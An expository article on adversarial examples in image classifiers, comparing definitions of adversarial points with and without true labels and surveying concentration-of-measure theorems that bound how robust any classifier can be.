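# Adversarial examples as a property of the hypothesis class: what can be derived without true labels

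## Classifiers, hypothesis classes and decision boundaries

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, changes its answer. For example, a neural network recognises a panda in a photograph, an attacker changes the pixels by amounts too small to see, and the same network now reports a different animal. Researchers disagree about the cause. Some attribute it to the training data, others to the training procedure, and others to the set of functions from which training picks and the way those functions divide the space of inputs. If the last group is right, adversarial examples would occur whatever the categories meant, and a mathematician could prove that they exist without knowing the correct answer for any input.

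### Scores, thresholds and boundaries

A computer stores an image as a list of d numbers, so the image is a point x in d-dimensional space. A simple classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds the products and a constant b to get a score, and reports whether the score is above or below a threshold of zero: h(x) = sign(w·x + b). For example, with d = 2, weights 1 and −1, and b = 0, the point (0.60, 0.50) has score 0.10 and is classified as positive, while (0.54, 0.56) has score −0.02 and is classified as negative. With more than two categories, the classifier computes a score for each and reports the category with the highest score.

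A neural network replaces the single weighted sum with many. In *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, Petersen and Zech (2025) define a neuron as a weighted sum plus a constant, passed through a fixed function such as one that turns negative values into zero. The outputs of one layer of neurons are the inputs of the next. The network still makes its prediction by comparing scores.

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the prediction switches from one category to another. For the linear classifier it is flat (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three), and the distance from x to it is |w·x + b| divided by the length of w. In the small example above, the first point lies 0.07 from the boundary. A network's boundary can bend, fold and enclose separate regions, and no comparably simple formula gives the distance to it. For either classifier, a small change to an input can flip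 the prediction only if the boundary is close to that input. Much of the theory of adversarial examples is therefore about how close a boundary must come to the inputs people care about.

### The class, the learning rule and the true labelling

A classifier, also called a hypothesis, is a function from inputs to categories. A hypothesis class is the set of functions a learner can choose from. For example, all linear classifiers on d numbers form a class, and each is specified by d weights and a constant. All networks of one architecture form another class, and each is specified by millions of weights.

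A learning rule uses labelled training points to choose one hypothesis from the class. The textbook rule is empirical risk minimisation, which chooses the hypothesis with the lowest average loss over the training points. The loss is a number that grows as a prediction departs from the given label. For networks, engineers approximate this rule by gradient descent, starting from random weights and repeatedly adjusting them in the direction that lowers the loss. The distinction between class and rule matters here because only the rule uses labels, so the class can be defined before anyone has labelled a picture.

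The input distribution and the true labelling are defined independently of the learner. The input distribution gives the probability of each input. Photographs fill a tiny part of the space of possible images, and a random point in that space looks like static. The true labelling assigns each input its correct category. Petersen and Zech model it on human judgement and give it an extra value, zero, for images that show nothing relevant. They also define it for inputs outside the input distribution. A panda photograph with noise added is no longer an image that a camera would produce, but a person still calls it a panda. So a classifier can agree with the true labelling on every input that occurs and still have adversarial examples outside the input distribution.

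### What counts as a small change

Defining an adversarial example requires a limit on how far an attacker may move an input and a way to measure that distance. The Euclidean norm measures the straight-line length of the change. The maximum norm is the largest change to any single number in the input. The Hamming distance counts how many numbers changed, regardless of how much. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples with Small Hamming Distance* (Shamir, Safran and colleagues, 2019) bases its theory on the Hamming distance.

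Experiments mostly use the maximum norm, and the most common setting is a perturbation size of 8/255 on CIFAR-10. This dataset holds 60,000 colour images in ten categories, such as cat, ship and truck (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). Each image is 32 by 32 pixels, with a red, a green and a blue value for every pixel, which makes 3,072 values in all. The values are whole numbers from 0 to 255, which researchers usually rescale to lie between 0 and 1. At a perturbation size of 8/255, an attacker may raise or lower each value independently by up to 8 on the original scale, about 3% of the full range. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained and tested at this size in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, and *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) still uses it as the default.

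Under this budget, each number can take 17 values (eight steps down, eight up, or no change), so a typical image has around 10^3780 permitted variants. An attacker who uses the whole budget moves the image a Euclidean distance of about 1.74. Changing a single blue value from 0 to 1 moves it a Euclidean distance of only 1 and the smallest possible Hamming distance, yet no change is larger in the maximum norm. A theorem about small perturbations in one norm may therefore mean little in another.

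### The discovery in trained networks

Modern work on adversarial examples began with Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took an image that a network classified correctly, chose a wrong category, and looked for the smallest change that would make the network assign the image to that category while keeping all pixel values valid. Solving this problem exactly is infeasible for a network, so they used an approximation that penalised both the size of the change and the network's loss on the wrong category, adjusting the balance between the two until the prediction switched.

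The method worked on every image tested. The networks included small ones for handwritten digits, AlexNet, which was a leading image classifier at the time, and a network of about a billion parameters trained on YouTube images. For AlexNet, the average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 steps. Random noise was much less effective. When noise made handwritten digits hardly readable, a network still classified 51% of them correctly, but deliberately chosen changes about one-sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to zero.

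Another experiment by Szegedy and colleagues did more to turn attention away from the individual model. They split 60,000 digit images into two halves, trained networks on each, and tested networks on adversarial examples made for others. Examples made for a network trained on one half raised the error of a network trained on the other half to only 5.9%, against 2.4% for random noise of similar size. When they enlarged the changes to a distortion of 0.1, the error rose to 43%, against 2.7% for noise. An accident of one training run could hardly explain why networks with no training images in common failed on the same inputs, although a shared architecture, learning rule or data source could. The researchers guessed that adversarial inputs might be extremely improbable and yet lie close to nearly every image, much as there is a rational number close to every real one. They said they did not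 understand how often such inputs occur.

Later attackers found a method that needs less computation. For each number in the image, the gradient shows whether a small increase would raise or lower the network's loss, and how steeply. The attacker moves every number one step in the direction that raises the loss, pulls back any number beyond the permitted distance, and repeats until the prediction changes. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) used a single step; Mądry and colleagues used up to 20 on CIFAR-10. Computing the loss requires a label, but an attacker who does not know the correct one can use the network's own prediction instead.

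Defences have improved, but accuracy under attack is still lower than accuracy on unaltered images. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist attack classified 87.3% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images correctly and 45.8% under their 20-step attack. *Auto-ART* (2026) lists ten models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard for such defences, with accuracies under attack between 43.21% and 70.69%. The highest is for a model by Wang and colleagues, which *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks fifth on the leaderboard, so the record is somewhat higher.

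### Four meanings of "a property of the class"

The claim that adversarial examples are a property of the hypothesis class can mean at least four things, and a toy class shows how they differ. Its inputs are the numbers from 0 to 1, all equally likely. Each classifier in the class splits this interval into the same 1,000 cells of equal width and assigns a plus or a minus to every cell, in any combination. An input is vulnerable if the classifier gives the opposite sign to some other input within 0.01 of it.

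The broadest kind of claim covers every classifier. Any function on this interval that uses both signs, whether or not it belongs to the class, has to switch somewhere, and all inputs within 0.01 of the switch are vulnerable, so at least 1% of inputs are vulnerable. The two constant functions have no boundary and so no vulnerable inputs, which is why a theorem of this type always includes a condition. Shamir and colleagues note that the well-known high-dimensional versions assume that each category takes up a large share of the space. They object that natural images may be a tiny fraction of the inputs that a network puts in their category, and that if the images lie deep inside it, a theorem about most points does not apply to them.

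If we choose a member of the class by tossing a fair coin for each cell, an input is safe only if about 20 neighbouring cells all match its own, which has a probability of roughly one in a million. The typical member is therefore vulnerable almost everywhere, far more than the guaranteed 1%. But any claim about the typical member depends on a probability distribution over the class, and a different distribution can reverse the conclusion. For networks, the usual choice is to draw the weights at random, as in *Adversarial Noises Are Linearly Separable for (Nearly) Random Neural Networks* (2022). It is a separate question whether trained networks resemble these random ones.

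Other claims cover all members of a restricted form or size. In the toy class, the members that switch sign exactly once have at most 2% vulnerable inputs, and exactly 2% if the switch lies well inside the interval. Among real classifiers, Goodfellow and colleagues argued from the linear form, in which many tiny changes add up to a large change in score. Mądry and colleagues studied size, and found that small networks trained against a strong attack assigned every image to the same category, although ordinary training of the same networks gave accurate classifiers. A constant prediction is useless but perfectly robust. The claim that a small network cannot be both robust and accurate depends on the correct labels, because accuracy is measured against them.

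The last kind of claim concerns only the member of the class that a learning rule returns. Suppose the toy learner has two training points, 0 labelled minus and 1 labelled plus. A rule that copies the sign of the nearest training point returns a function that changes sign once, in the middle, and is vulnerable on 2% of inputs. A rule that keeps the two given signs and sets the remaining cells by coin toss returns a function that is vulnerable almost everywhere. Both rules choose from the same class and fit the training data perfectly. *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (Barati, Safabakhsh and Rahmati, 2021) gives a less artificial example with the same two training points, in which two rules return polynomials of equal degree, one crossing zero once and the other oscillating.

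A class of networks, too, may well contain robust classifiers that training misses. Goodfellow and colleagues note that a large enough network can approximate essentially any function, including robust ones, but that this does not guarantee that a training algorithm will find them. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, constructed classification tasks in which a modest number of examples contains enough information to identify a robust classifier, but no efficient algorithm of a broad type can do so.

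These claims differ in strength, but some of them can't be ranked against each other. A theorem about every classifier also covers typical and trained members that meet its condition. A theorem about all members of a limited form covers whichever of them a learning rule returns. But claims about typical members and claims about trained members don't imply each other. In the toy class, for example, nearly all members are vulnerable nearly everywhere, yet the nearest-point rule returns one of the rare exceptions. One robust classifier that satisfies the condition refutes a claim about every classifier but not a claim about typical members. Tests on trained networks, which make up most of the experimental record, bear most directly on what learning rules return.

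The percentages in the toy class were calculated from the functions, the interval and the distance 0.01. The meaning of plus and minus didn't matter, and the two training labels could have been wrong without changing the percentages. Real cases are more complicated, partly because researchers disagree about how to define an adversarial point. Petersen and Zech's definition requires the true labelling, while Barati and colleagues deliberately leave it out. Which of these claims can be proved for realistic classifiers from the class and the input space alone, without true labels?

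## Definitions of an adversarial point, with and without true labels

An attacker moves an input x to a nearby input x′, and the classifier h outputs h(x′). Whether the attack worked depends on what we compare h(x′) with. Szegedy and colleagues compared it with h(x), the classifier's answer on the original input. Mądry and colleagues compared it with the correct label of x. A third option is to compare it with the correct label of x′, which may differ from that of x. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) points out that these comparisons lead to three definitions of an adversarial point, which can give very different results. Only the first definition can be used without true labels.

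### The three definitions

Let c be the true labelling and r the maximum perturbation size. An input x is vulnerable if some x′ within distance r of x meets the condition in the table.

| Definition | Condition on x′ | Correct categories needed |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | h(x′) ≠ h(x) | none |
| Corrupted instance | h(x′) ≠ c(x) | that of x |
| Error region | h(x′) ≠ c(x′) | those of all inputs within r of x |

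Diochnos and colleagues derive two measurements from each definition. Risk is the probability that an input drawn from the input distribution is vulnerable at a given r. Robustness is the average distance from an input to the nearest x′ that meets the definition's condition.

Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, use other names for the two definitions that involve labels. A classifier is safe under the corrupted-instance definition if it is "constant in the ball", meaning that it gives the category of x to every input within r of x. It is safe under the error-region definition if it is "exact in the ball", meaning that it agrees with the true labelling at each of those inputs. Gourdeau and colleagues prefer the exact version but concede that it is hard to evaluate, because the learner must know the correct categories of inputs outside the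 training set, for example by asking a person about each one. A single image has far too many permitted variants for a person to label them all. Benchmarks use the constant version because it needs only one label per image, which the test set already supplies.

The three definitions in the table are equivalent if two assumptions hold. The first is that the classifier is right about every original input, so h(x) = c(x). This is false for real networks, which get some unaltered images wrong. The second is that no permitted change alters the correct category, so c(x′) = c(x). This is plausible for photographs and tiny changes.

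### A worked example

Suppose inputs are uniform between −1 and 1, and the correct label is minus below 0 and plus from 0 upwards. A classifier has learned nearly the right rule but switches at 0.1, so it is wrong between 0 and 0.1, which is 5% of inputs. The attacker may move an input by r = 0.05.

Under the prediction-change definition, the vulnerable inputs lie between 0.05 and 0.15, which is 5% of the total. Under the corrupted-instance definition, they lie between 0 and 0.15, or 7.5%, because the classifier already misclassifies inputs from 0 to 0.1 and the attacker can push those between 0.1 and 0.15 below the switch. Under the error-region definition, they lie between −0.05 and 0.15, or 10%, because the attacker can also push inputs between −0.05 and 0 into the region where the classifier is wrong.

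Without true labels, the prediction-change definition counts some corrections as vulnerabilities and misses some errors. The classifier wrongly labels 0.07 as minus. Moving it to 0.11 changes the prediction to plus, so 0.07 is vulnerable under this definition even though the new prediction is correct. Half of the 5% are like this. When the attacker moves −0.02 to 0.02, the correct label becomes plus, but the classifier still predicts minus. The definition misses this error because the prediction hasn't changed.

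We can repeat the calculation for a perfect classifier, which switches at 0, and for a useless one, which always answers plus:

| Definition | Switches at 0.1 | Switches at 0 (perfect) | Always plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | 5% | 5% | 0% |
| Corrupted instance | 7.5% | 5% | 50% |
| Error region | 10% | 0% | 52.5% |

The useless classifier scores best of the three on the label-free measure, and the perfect classifier scores no better than the slightly wrong one.

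The gap can be much wider. Diochnos and colleagues studied a textbook problem in which each input is a string of random bits, the correct answer is yes if every bit on a hidden list is 1, and the learner has to work out the list. One of the two algorithms they tested, FIND-S, starts with all the bits on its own list and removes a bit only when a training example has the answer yes and a 0 in that position. With 100-bit strings and a hidden list of 20 bits, only about one string in a million has the answer yes, so after a few thousand examples the algorithm will almost certainly still have all 100 bits on its list. Its classifier then answers no to practically every string and is wrong on about one in a million.

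To change this classifier's answer, an attacker has to turn every 0 in the string into a 1, which takes about 50 flips. Turning only the 0s on the hidden list into 1s takes about ten flips and makes the correct answer yes, while the classifier still answers no. So the robustness is about 50 bits under the prediction-change definition and about 10 under the error-region definition. In their experiments, Diochnos and colleagues found that robustness under the prediction-change definition is generally about half the length of the learner's list. Under the error-region definition, it is about half the length of the learner's list or the hidden list, whichever is shorter. They recommend the error-region definition for this reason, and treat the other two as approximations for when nobody knows the correct category of x′.

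### Perfect classifiers

A classifier that equals the true labelling has an error-region risk of zero at any r, because it gets no input wrong. Its risk under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions can be anything up to 100%. Gourdeau and colleagues give the example of parity, where the correct label depends on whether the number of 1s among certain chosen bits is odd or even. Flipping any one of those bits changes the correct label, so at r = 1 every input counts as vulnerable under these two definitions, even though the changed predictions are all correct.

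Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, tried to repair the definition by comparing the classifier with a reference classifier, which for images is human vision. A change is adversarial only if the two agreed on the original input and the change alters the classifier's category but not the reference's. In the worked example, only the inputs between 0.1 and 0.15, or 2.5%, still count as adversarial, and for the perfect classifier none do.

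With this repair, they could prove that accuracy and robustness don't conflict, at least in principle. A Bayes classifier has the lowest ordinary error that any function can achieve. If it serves as the reference, then any classifier that minimises ordinary error plus a fixed multiple of adversarial risk is also a Bayes classifier. The theorem assumes that the learner can choose from all measurable functions. A restricted hypothesis class might not contain a Bayes classifier, and then the theorem doesn't apply.

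Definitions that use the correct category of x′ also have a weakness. Gourdeau and colleagues describe a distribution of bit strings in which the first two bits are always equal. The correct answer is either the first bit or the second, and a learner can't determine which from any amount of data, because the two rules agree on every string in the distribution. The rules disagree when an attacker flips one of the two bits, and whatever classifier the learner returns, its error-region risk averages at least 50% over the two possible rules. So under this definition, whether a classifier is robust can depend on the correct answers for inputs that never occur naturally, and somebody has to decide what those answers are.

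### Existence and prevalence

It is easy to prove without labels that adversarial pairs exist for any classifier that makes at least two different predictions. If two inputs get different predictions, the point halfway between them gets a different prediction from at least one of them. That point and that input form a new pair, half as far apart. Repeating this step gives pairs with different predictions that are as close together as we like. The argument only requires the input space to be connected, meaning that we can travel from one input to the other without leaving it. For strings of bits, where the smallest possible change is one bit, a similar argument finds a single flip that changes the prediction.

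For CIFAR-10, five halvings are enough. Two images differ by at most 1 in each colour value, so the final pair differs by at most 1/32 (0.03125), just under the standard budget of 8/255 (about 0.03137). Any network that gives more than one answer therefore assigns different categories to some pair of inputs within that budget of each other. The same is true of a person who sorts the images without abstaining. Such a pair might be two blends of a cat and a truck, where a change of answer is not a concern.

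The existence of adversarial points is therefore trivial. The discovery by Szegedy and colleagues was surprising because their method worked on every photograph they tried. A theorem that explains this has to show that most inputs, or most natural inputs, lie within r of the decision boundary. As Shamir and colleagues pointed out, that doesn't follow from the existence of some such inputs.

The gaps between data points determine whether any natural input has to be vulnerable. Gourdeau and colleagues consider the case where the balls around the data points overlap to form one connected region. No classifier, including the true labelling, can then have a corrupted-instance risk of zero unless the correct answer is the same everywhere. If instead the data form clusters with wide gaps between them, and each cluster belongs to one category, a boundary can run through the gaps without coming within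 r of any natural input. The existence argument still holds, but the pairs it proves to exist are all in the gaps. The theorems about every classifier establish prevalence as well as existence by assuming something about the shape of the input distribution.

### Three senses of "without labels"

A researcher who claims to derive adversarial examples without labels may mean that the definition uses no labels. This is true of the prediction-change definition and the one Barati and colleagues use. An argument about such points can still depend on labels. For example, Suggala and colleagues consider two inputs within r of each other whose correct categories differ. Any classifier that is right about both must change its prediction between them, so both are vulnerable under the prediction-change definition. This argument depends on the two correct labels and the assumption that the classifier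 predicts both correctly.

A proof can also avoid assumptions about the true labels even when the definition includes them. Diochnos and colleagues prove such a result for strings of n random bits. If a classifier is wrong on 1% of strings, an attacker who may change a number of bits proportional to √n can raise the error to 50%. The result uses the error-region definition, because its conclusion is about misclassification. The true labelling can be any function, since the proof uses only the size of the set where the classifier and the true labelling disagree. The proof needs the initial 1% error because an attacker cannot make a classifier with no errors misclassify any string.

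The third possibility is that no labels went into producing the classifier. A network with random weights has not been trained on any data, so any vulnerability it has must come from the architecture, the distribution of the weights and the inputs. We can still measure that vulnerability with any of the three definitions. However, under the corrupted-instance definition, most inputs to an untrained network with ten output categories will count as vulnerable simply because the network's predictions are wrong. The prediction-change definition is therefore the informative one for untrained networks.

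The definition without true labels matters most for whether adversarial examples are a property of the hypothesis class, because a class comes without a labelling. If a theorem holds for every labelling, its conclusion can be about real errors and still follow from the class and the input distribution.

### The label-free part of ordinary adversarial error

The prediction-change definition ranks a constant classifier above a perfect one, but it still captures part of the error rates that people report. Benchmarks use the corrupted-instance definition, and the inputs vulnerable under that definition are exactly those that the classifier gets wrong together with those vulnerable under the prediction-change definition. To see this, consider an input x. If the classifier already gets x wrong, the attacker doesn't need to change it. If the prediction varies within r of x, at least one of the available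 predictions differs from c(x), whatever c(x) is, and the attacker can choose that one. Otherwise the classifier gives the correct answer everywhere within r of x, and x is safe.

The corrupted-instance risk is therefore never smaller than the prediction-change risk. If someone proves, without using labels, that 40% of photographs lie within r of a network's boundary, then the network's accuracy under attack cannot exceed 60%, whatever the true labels are. The error-region definition provides no such guarantee, because a perfect classifier has zero error-region risk even if many photographs lie near its boundary.

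Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, write this as an equation:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

The robust error (the corrupted-instance risk) is the sum of the natural error and the boundary error. The natural error is the ordinary error rate, and the boundary error is the proportion of inputs that the classifier gets right but that lie within r of its decision boundary. In the worked example, the robust error of 7.5% is the sum of 5% and 2.5%. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist attack has a robust error of 54.2%, made up of a natural error of 12.7% and a boundary error of 41.5%. The attack may have missed some vulnerable images, so the true boundary error may be higher. At least 41.5% of the test images are so close to the network's boundary that a permitted change alters the prediction,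 and this would still be true if all the labels were shuffled.

Zhang and colleagues present their result as a formal justification for the existence of adversarial examples. On their account, models are vulnerable because much of the data lies close to the decision boundary. This is correct, but it doesn't explain why the boundary is there. The equation was more useful as the basis for their defence, TRADES, which trains a network on the sum of two terms. The first rewards correct predictions, and the second, which uses no labels, penalises any difference between the prediction at x and the predictions at nearby points. TRADES raised accuracy under attack to about 57%, when a group of earlier defences had reached about 47% at most.

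Since the second term contains no label, a developer can also compute it on unlabelled images. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, split the robust error into an accuracy part and a stability part, and trained for stability on unlabelled images. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports a similar experiment on CIFAR-10, in which unlabelled images gave over 95% of the improvement that the same number of labelled images would have given. The networks still needed some labelled images, 4,000 in the CIFAR-10 experiment. Without any, training for stability alone could produce a classifier that gives every image the same label, since such a classifier is perfectly stable.

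The boundary error in the equation isn't quite free of labels, because it includes only inputs that the classifier gets right. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, remove this restriction. Their boundary susceptibility probability, B, is the probability that the prediction varies within r of a random input, which is the same as the prediction-change risk. They also allow for categories that the input doesn't fully determine. For example, two patients may have identical measurements although only one of them has cancer. Even the Bayes classifier then makes errors, so they measure how far a classifier's error exceeds that minimum. Let E₀ be this excess without an attack and Eᵣ the excess under attack. For every classifier and every distribution,

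½(E₀ + B) ≤ Eᵣ ≤ E₀ + B.

In the worked example, E₀ and B are both 5%, so the excess under attack must lie between 5% and 10%, and it is 7.5%.

The proof treats one input at a time. Suppose that at x the less likely category has probability p, which is at most ½. The Bayes classifier chooses the likelier category and errs with probability p. If the prediction doesn't vary within r of x, the excess error is the same as without an attack. If it does vary, the attacker can produce a wrong answer whichever category is correct, so the error probability is 1 and the excess is 1 − p, which lies between ½ and 1. B counts every such input as 1, so it overstates the excess error there by at most a factor of two. It remains to check that adding E₀ keeps the total within the stated limits, and then to average over all inputs.

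For a fixed classifier, labels affect the error under attack mainly through ordinary accuracy, and B depends only on where the classifier draws its boundaries and how the inputs are distributed. But how small B can be for an accurate classifier does depend on the labels. Zhang, Peng and Yang consider an interval where the more likely label is plus in one part and minus in another. A classifier that gives one answer throughout the interval loses accuracy, while one that changes its answer to match the more likely label has a boundary in the interval, which makes the inputs near it vulnerable. Every classifier has at least one of these problems, even if it was built with exact knowledge of the distribution.

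Zhang and colleagues constructed an extreme case in 2019. Inputs are uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, and the correct label alternates between minus and plus in stripes of width r. The perfect classifier has a natural error of 0% but a robust error of 100%, because every input lies within r of a stripe with the opposite label. A classifier that always predicts plus has a lower robust error, 50%, though its natural error is also 50%. The error-region definition reverses the robust ranking, giving the perfect classifier a risk of 0% and the constant one a risk of 100%.

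### How far the attacker may move an input

In the striped example, r may be too large for the problem. Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, argue that the permitted r should depend on the distribution. They start from a smaller case with two equally likely inputs that are less than r apart and in different categories. The accurate classifier has a robust error of 100%, and a constant classifier has 50%, the lowest possible. A learner that minimizes robust error will therefore misclassify half the inputs, however much data it has.

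To find a suitable r, Chowdhury and Urner define the margin rate, which is the proportion of inputs within r of the boundary of a Bayes classifier. This is the prediction-change risk of the best classifier instead of the learned one. In the worked example the margin rate equals r, so at r = 0.05 it is 5%. If r is small enough that the margin rate is at most some small number ε, then the Bayes classifier's robust error is within ε of the lowest possible robust error, and the ordinary error of any optimally robust classifier is within ε of the lowest possible ordinary error. They also show that for some distributions, an r only slightly above this limit makes the most accurate and the most robust classifier disagree on half of all inputs.

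Suggala and colleagues saw this limit in a simulation. They drew 100,000 points from two squares separated by a gap of width 2. A point had a 70% chance of belonging to the category "plus" in one square and a 30% chance in the other. They then trained linear classifiers to resist changes of size r in the maximum norm. The ordinary error stayed at 30%, the lowest possible, for r up to 1, which is half the width of the gap. For larger r, the error could rise.

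The dependence on r also complicates the label-free definition. The condition h(x′) ≠ h(x) doesn't include the correct category, but a change of prediction is a fault only if the correct category stays the same within r, and someone has to look at the images to know that. Suggala and colleagues reproduce some altered images whose correct category arguably does change, including handwritten digits with 4.5% of their pixels altered and CIFAR-10 images moved by a Euclidean distance of up to 6. The standard budget of 8/255 allows a distance of only 1.74 (assuming that both are on a scale from 0 to 1), so these CIFAR-10 images are not evidence that 8/255 is too large. But 8/255 is a reasonable choice because of how people judge the images, not because of anything about the networks.

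Chowdhury and Urner go further and argue that no single r is right for a whole distribution. For example, a distribution might have two pairs of inputs, one on the left and one on the right, with the upper input of each pair in one category and the lower input in the other. If the left pair are 0.2 apart and the right pair 1.1 apart, the left pair limit r to 0.1. A horizontal boundary that passes 0.1 from the lower right input then counts as optimally robust, although there is room on the right for a boundary 0.55 away from both inputs. Their adaptive robust loss allows a different distance at each input. A classifier should keep its prediction constant around x for as far as the Bayes classifier does. Under this loss the Bayes classifier has no errors beyond its ordinary ones, which is why they titled the later version of the paper *Robustness Should Not Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2022).

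In practice the Bayes classifier is unknown, so the permitted distance is estimated from the training data as a fraction of the distance from x to the nearest training point of another category. If the fraction is at most one half, balls around points of different categories never overlap. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, independently proposed a similar goal, the most robust classifier that is still as accurate as the Bayes classifier. Both proposals need labels to set how far an attacker may move a point, so neither can be applied to a hypothesis class alone. Theorems about the class alone have to treat the distance r as a free parameter and state how the proportion of vulnerable inputs grows with r.

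## Results for every classifier: isoperimetry and concentration of measure

The strongest theorems about adversarial examples restrict the input distribution but not the form of the classifier, which can be a neural network, a lookup table or a person labelling images. They all use one geometric fact: in many high-dimensional spaces, nearly every point is close to any given region of reasonable size. So if a classifier divides such a space into two sizeable parts, nearly every point is close to the boundary between them.

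### The proof on a sphere

Suppose that every input is a point on the surface of a sphere of radius 1 in n-dimensional space, with distance measured along the surface. A classifier with at least two answers divides the surface into regions, at most one of which covers more than half of it. Let R be a region that covers half or less, and call a point of R safe if every point within r of it gets the same prediction. How much of the sphere can the safe points of R cover?

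Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, begin with the complement of R, the set of points the classifier puts in other categories, which covers at least half of the sphere. They expand this set by adding all points within r of it. The added points are the vulnerable points of R, and the points still outside the expanded set are the safe part.

The size of the safe part depends on the shape of the border, and the border can have any shape. An isoperimetric inequality gets round this problem. The most familiar one states that of all surfaces enclosing a given volume, the sphere has the smallest area. The version needed here, first proved by Paul Lévy, states that among all sets covering at least half of the sphere, a half-sphere grows the least when we add the points within r. So the expanded complement is at least as large as an expanded half-sphere,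 wherever the classifier draws its borders. The growth of a half-sphere is something we can calculate. The part left outside it is at most

√(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)r²/2)

of the whole surface.

On an ordinary sphere, with n = 3 and r = 0.1, an expanded half-sphere leaves 45% of the surface uncovered, so most of R can be safe. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. With n = 3,072 and the same r, the exponent is about −15.4 and the safe part is at most 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ of the sphere, or one point in 7.4 million. A move of 0.1 is short on this sphere, where two random points are typically about 1.4 apart in a straight line.

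The squares of the 3,072 coordinates of a point on the unit sphere add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is about 0.018 in size. Take the half-sphere on which the first coordinate is positive. Its border is the equator, where that coordinate is zero, so a random point is typically only about 0.018 from the border. A move of 0.1 is more than five times that distance. By Lévy's theorem, no other way of halving the sphere leaves more points farther than a given distance from the border.

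The argument uses the prediction-change definition and no true labels. It also doesn't mention training or the size and form of the classifier.

### The cube and the choice of norm

Images with values between 0 and 1 fill a cube. The slowest-growing shape in a cube depends on the shape's volume and on r, so Shafahi and colleagues use an inequality that gives a minimum growth without identifying the shape. For Euclidean distance, the safe part of a region that fills at most half the cube takes up at most exp(−2πr²)/(2πr) of the cube's volume. The standard CIFAR-10 budget allows an image to move a Euclidean distance of up to 1.74, and at that r the safe part is at most about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the cube.

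But an attacker with the standard budget can't make every move of length 1.74, because no single value may change by more than 8/255. For the maximum norm, the theorem gives the same formula with r = 8/255. The upper bound on the safe part is then about 5 times the volume of the cube, which is uninformative because the safe part lies inside the cube.

A better proof wouldn't strengthen the bound much. Consider a classifier that labels images by whether the blue value of the top left pixel is above 0.5. Under the standard budget, only images whose blue value is within 0.031 of 0.5 are vulnerable, which is 6.3% of the cube. (With a Euclidean budget of 1.74, the attacker can set that value to anything, so every image is vulnerable.) A sharper form of the inequality implies that any set filling half of the cube must grow to at least 53.13% of it under the standard budget. This classifier's halves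 grow to 53.14%, so no classifier that splits the cube in half can be much more robust.

The maximum-norm bound is stronger when there are many categories. ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, has 1,000, so any classifier for it assigns at least one category no more than a thousandth of the cube. The sharper inequality then implies that, in at least 23% of that category's region, a change of 8/255 is enough to move an input out of the category.

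Shafahi and colleagues also bound the safe part of a region when attackers can change a few values by any amount. If the attacker may change k of the n values and the region fills at most half of the cube, its safe part fills at most 2·exp(−k²/n) of the cube. For n = 3,072 and k = 128, about 4% of the values, the safe part is less than 1% of the cube.

### Where true labels enter

These calculations assume points spread evenly over a sphere or a cube. Photographs are not spread evenly, so Shafahi and colleagues add a density factor V. If photographs of pandas are nowhere more than V times as dense as evenly spread points would be, then the fraction of them in the safe part of the sphere is at most V times the fraction of the sphere's area that part covers. In the example with r = 0.1, a V of 1,000 still means that at least 99.98% of panda photographs are either misclassified or vulnerable.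 At a V of 7.4 million, the guarantee disappears. True labels are needed only to decide which photographs show pandas when measuring their density.

Other theorems use labels to define the set of inputs that the classifier gets wrong. *Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) studies a classifier that has to tell which of two concentric spheres a point was drawn from, with inputs drawn uniformly from the spheres. *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2019) derives the *Adversarial Spheres* result from a more general one. If a classifier is wrong on 1% of points on a sphere of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions, the average distance from a point to the nearest error is at most 0.077. Reducing the error rate to one in a million only raises this limit to 0.117. The theorem does not apply to a classifier with no errors.

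*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) shows that concentration of measure in the input distribution is enough, without an isoperimetric inequality. Concentration of measure means that nearly all points lie close to any set of non-negligible probability. Suppose that any set with probability at least one half grows to more than 99% when we add all points within distance b. Let E be the set of inputs that a classifier gets wrong, and let its probability be 1%. Expanding E by b gives a set with probability more than one half. Otherwise, the points outside the expanded set would have probability at least one half, and expanding them by b would cover more than 99% of inputs and therefore reach E. This is impossible, because those points are all more than b from E. A second expansion by b then brings the probability above 99%, so an attacker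 who may move inputs by 2b can raise the error from 1% to over 99%.

Mahloujifar and colleagues list many spaces with this property, including spheres, Gaussian distributions and strings of random bits. Inputs made of independently drawn values also have it, whatever the distribution of each value, if the attacker is limited by the number of values they can change. For an input of 3,072 such values, a classifier with a 1% error rate has a 99% error rate against an attacker who may change 169 of them. Photographs don't fit this description because neighbouring pixels resemble each other.

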